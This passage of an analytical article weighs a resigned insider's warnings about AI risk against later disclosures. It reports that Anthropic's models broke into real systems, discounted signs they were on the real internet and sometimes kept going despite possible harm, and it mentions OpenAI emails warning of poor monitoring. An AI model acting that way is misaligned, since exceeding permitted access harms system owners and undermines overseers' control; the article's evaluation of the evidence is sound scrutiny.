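The disclosures about control only partly support him. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a further assessment of cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Gonzales reports that the company withdrew its earlier conclusion that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It now found that they had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and had sometimes continued despite the possibility of causing harm. But the models had always been trying to solve their assigned exercise, and the model behind the most worrying incident mostly stopped when researchers told it plainly that the effects were real.

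Anthropic had the complete records of the tests and still drew too strong a conclusion from them at first, which it later corrected. An insider with the same records can make the same mistake, in either direction, which is another reason to have someone outside the company read them.

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, The New York Times reported on the emails in which OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. The emails were the closest thing to the proof that Forlini wanted, though they did not come from Coxon. They support his statement that OpenAI was not acting responsibly, but they are not evidence about Anthropic, where he said he had seen no such compromise.

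Coxon's forecast of extinction differs because nobody would be left to confirm it. He gave no probability in his thread, so even if humanity reaches 2031 safely, that would not disprove his claim that extinction "could" happen. He told TIME that he hopes to work on describing what the world will look like as AI advances. He could make his warning easier to judge by saying what he expects AI systems to be doing by the end of 2027, and which results would persuade him that the danger is smaller than he thought.
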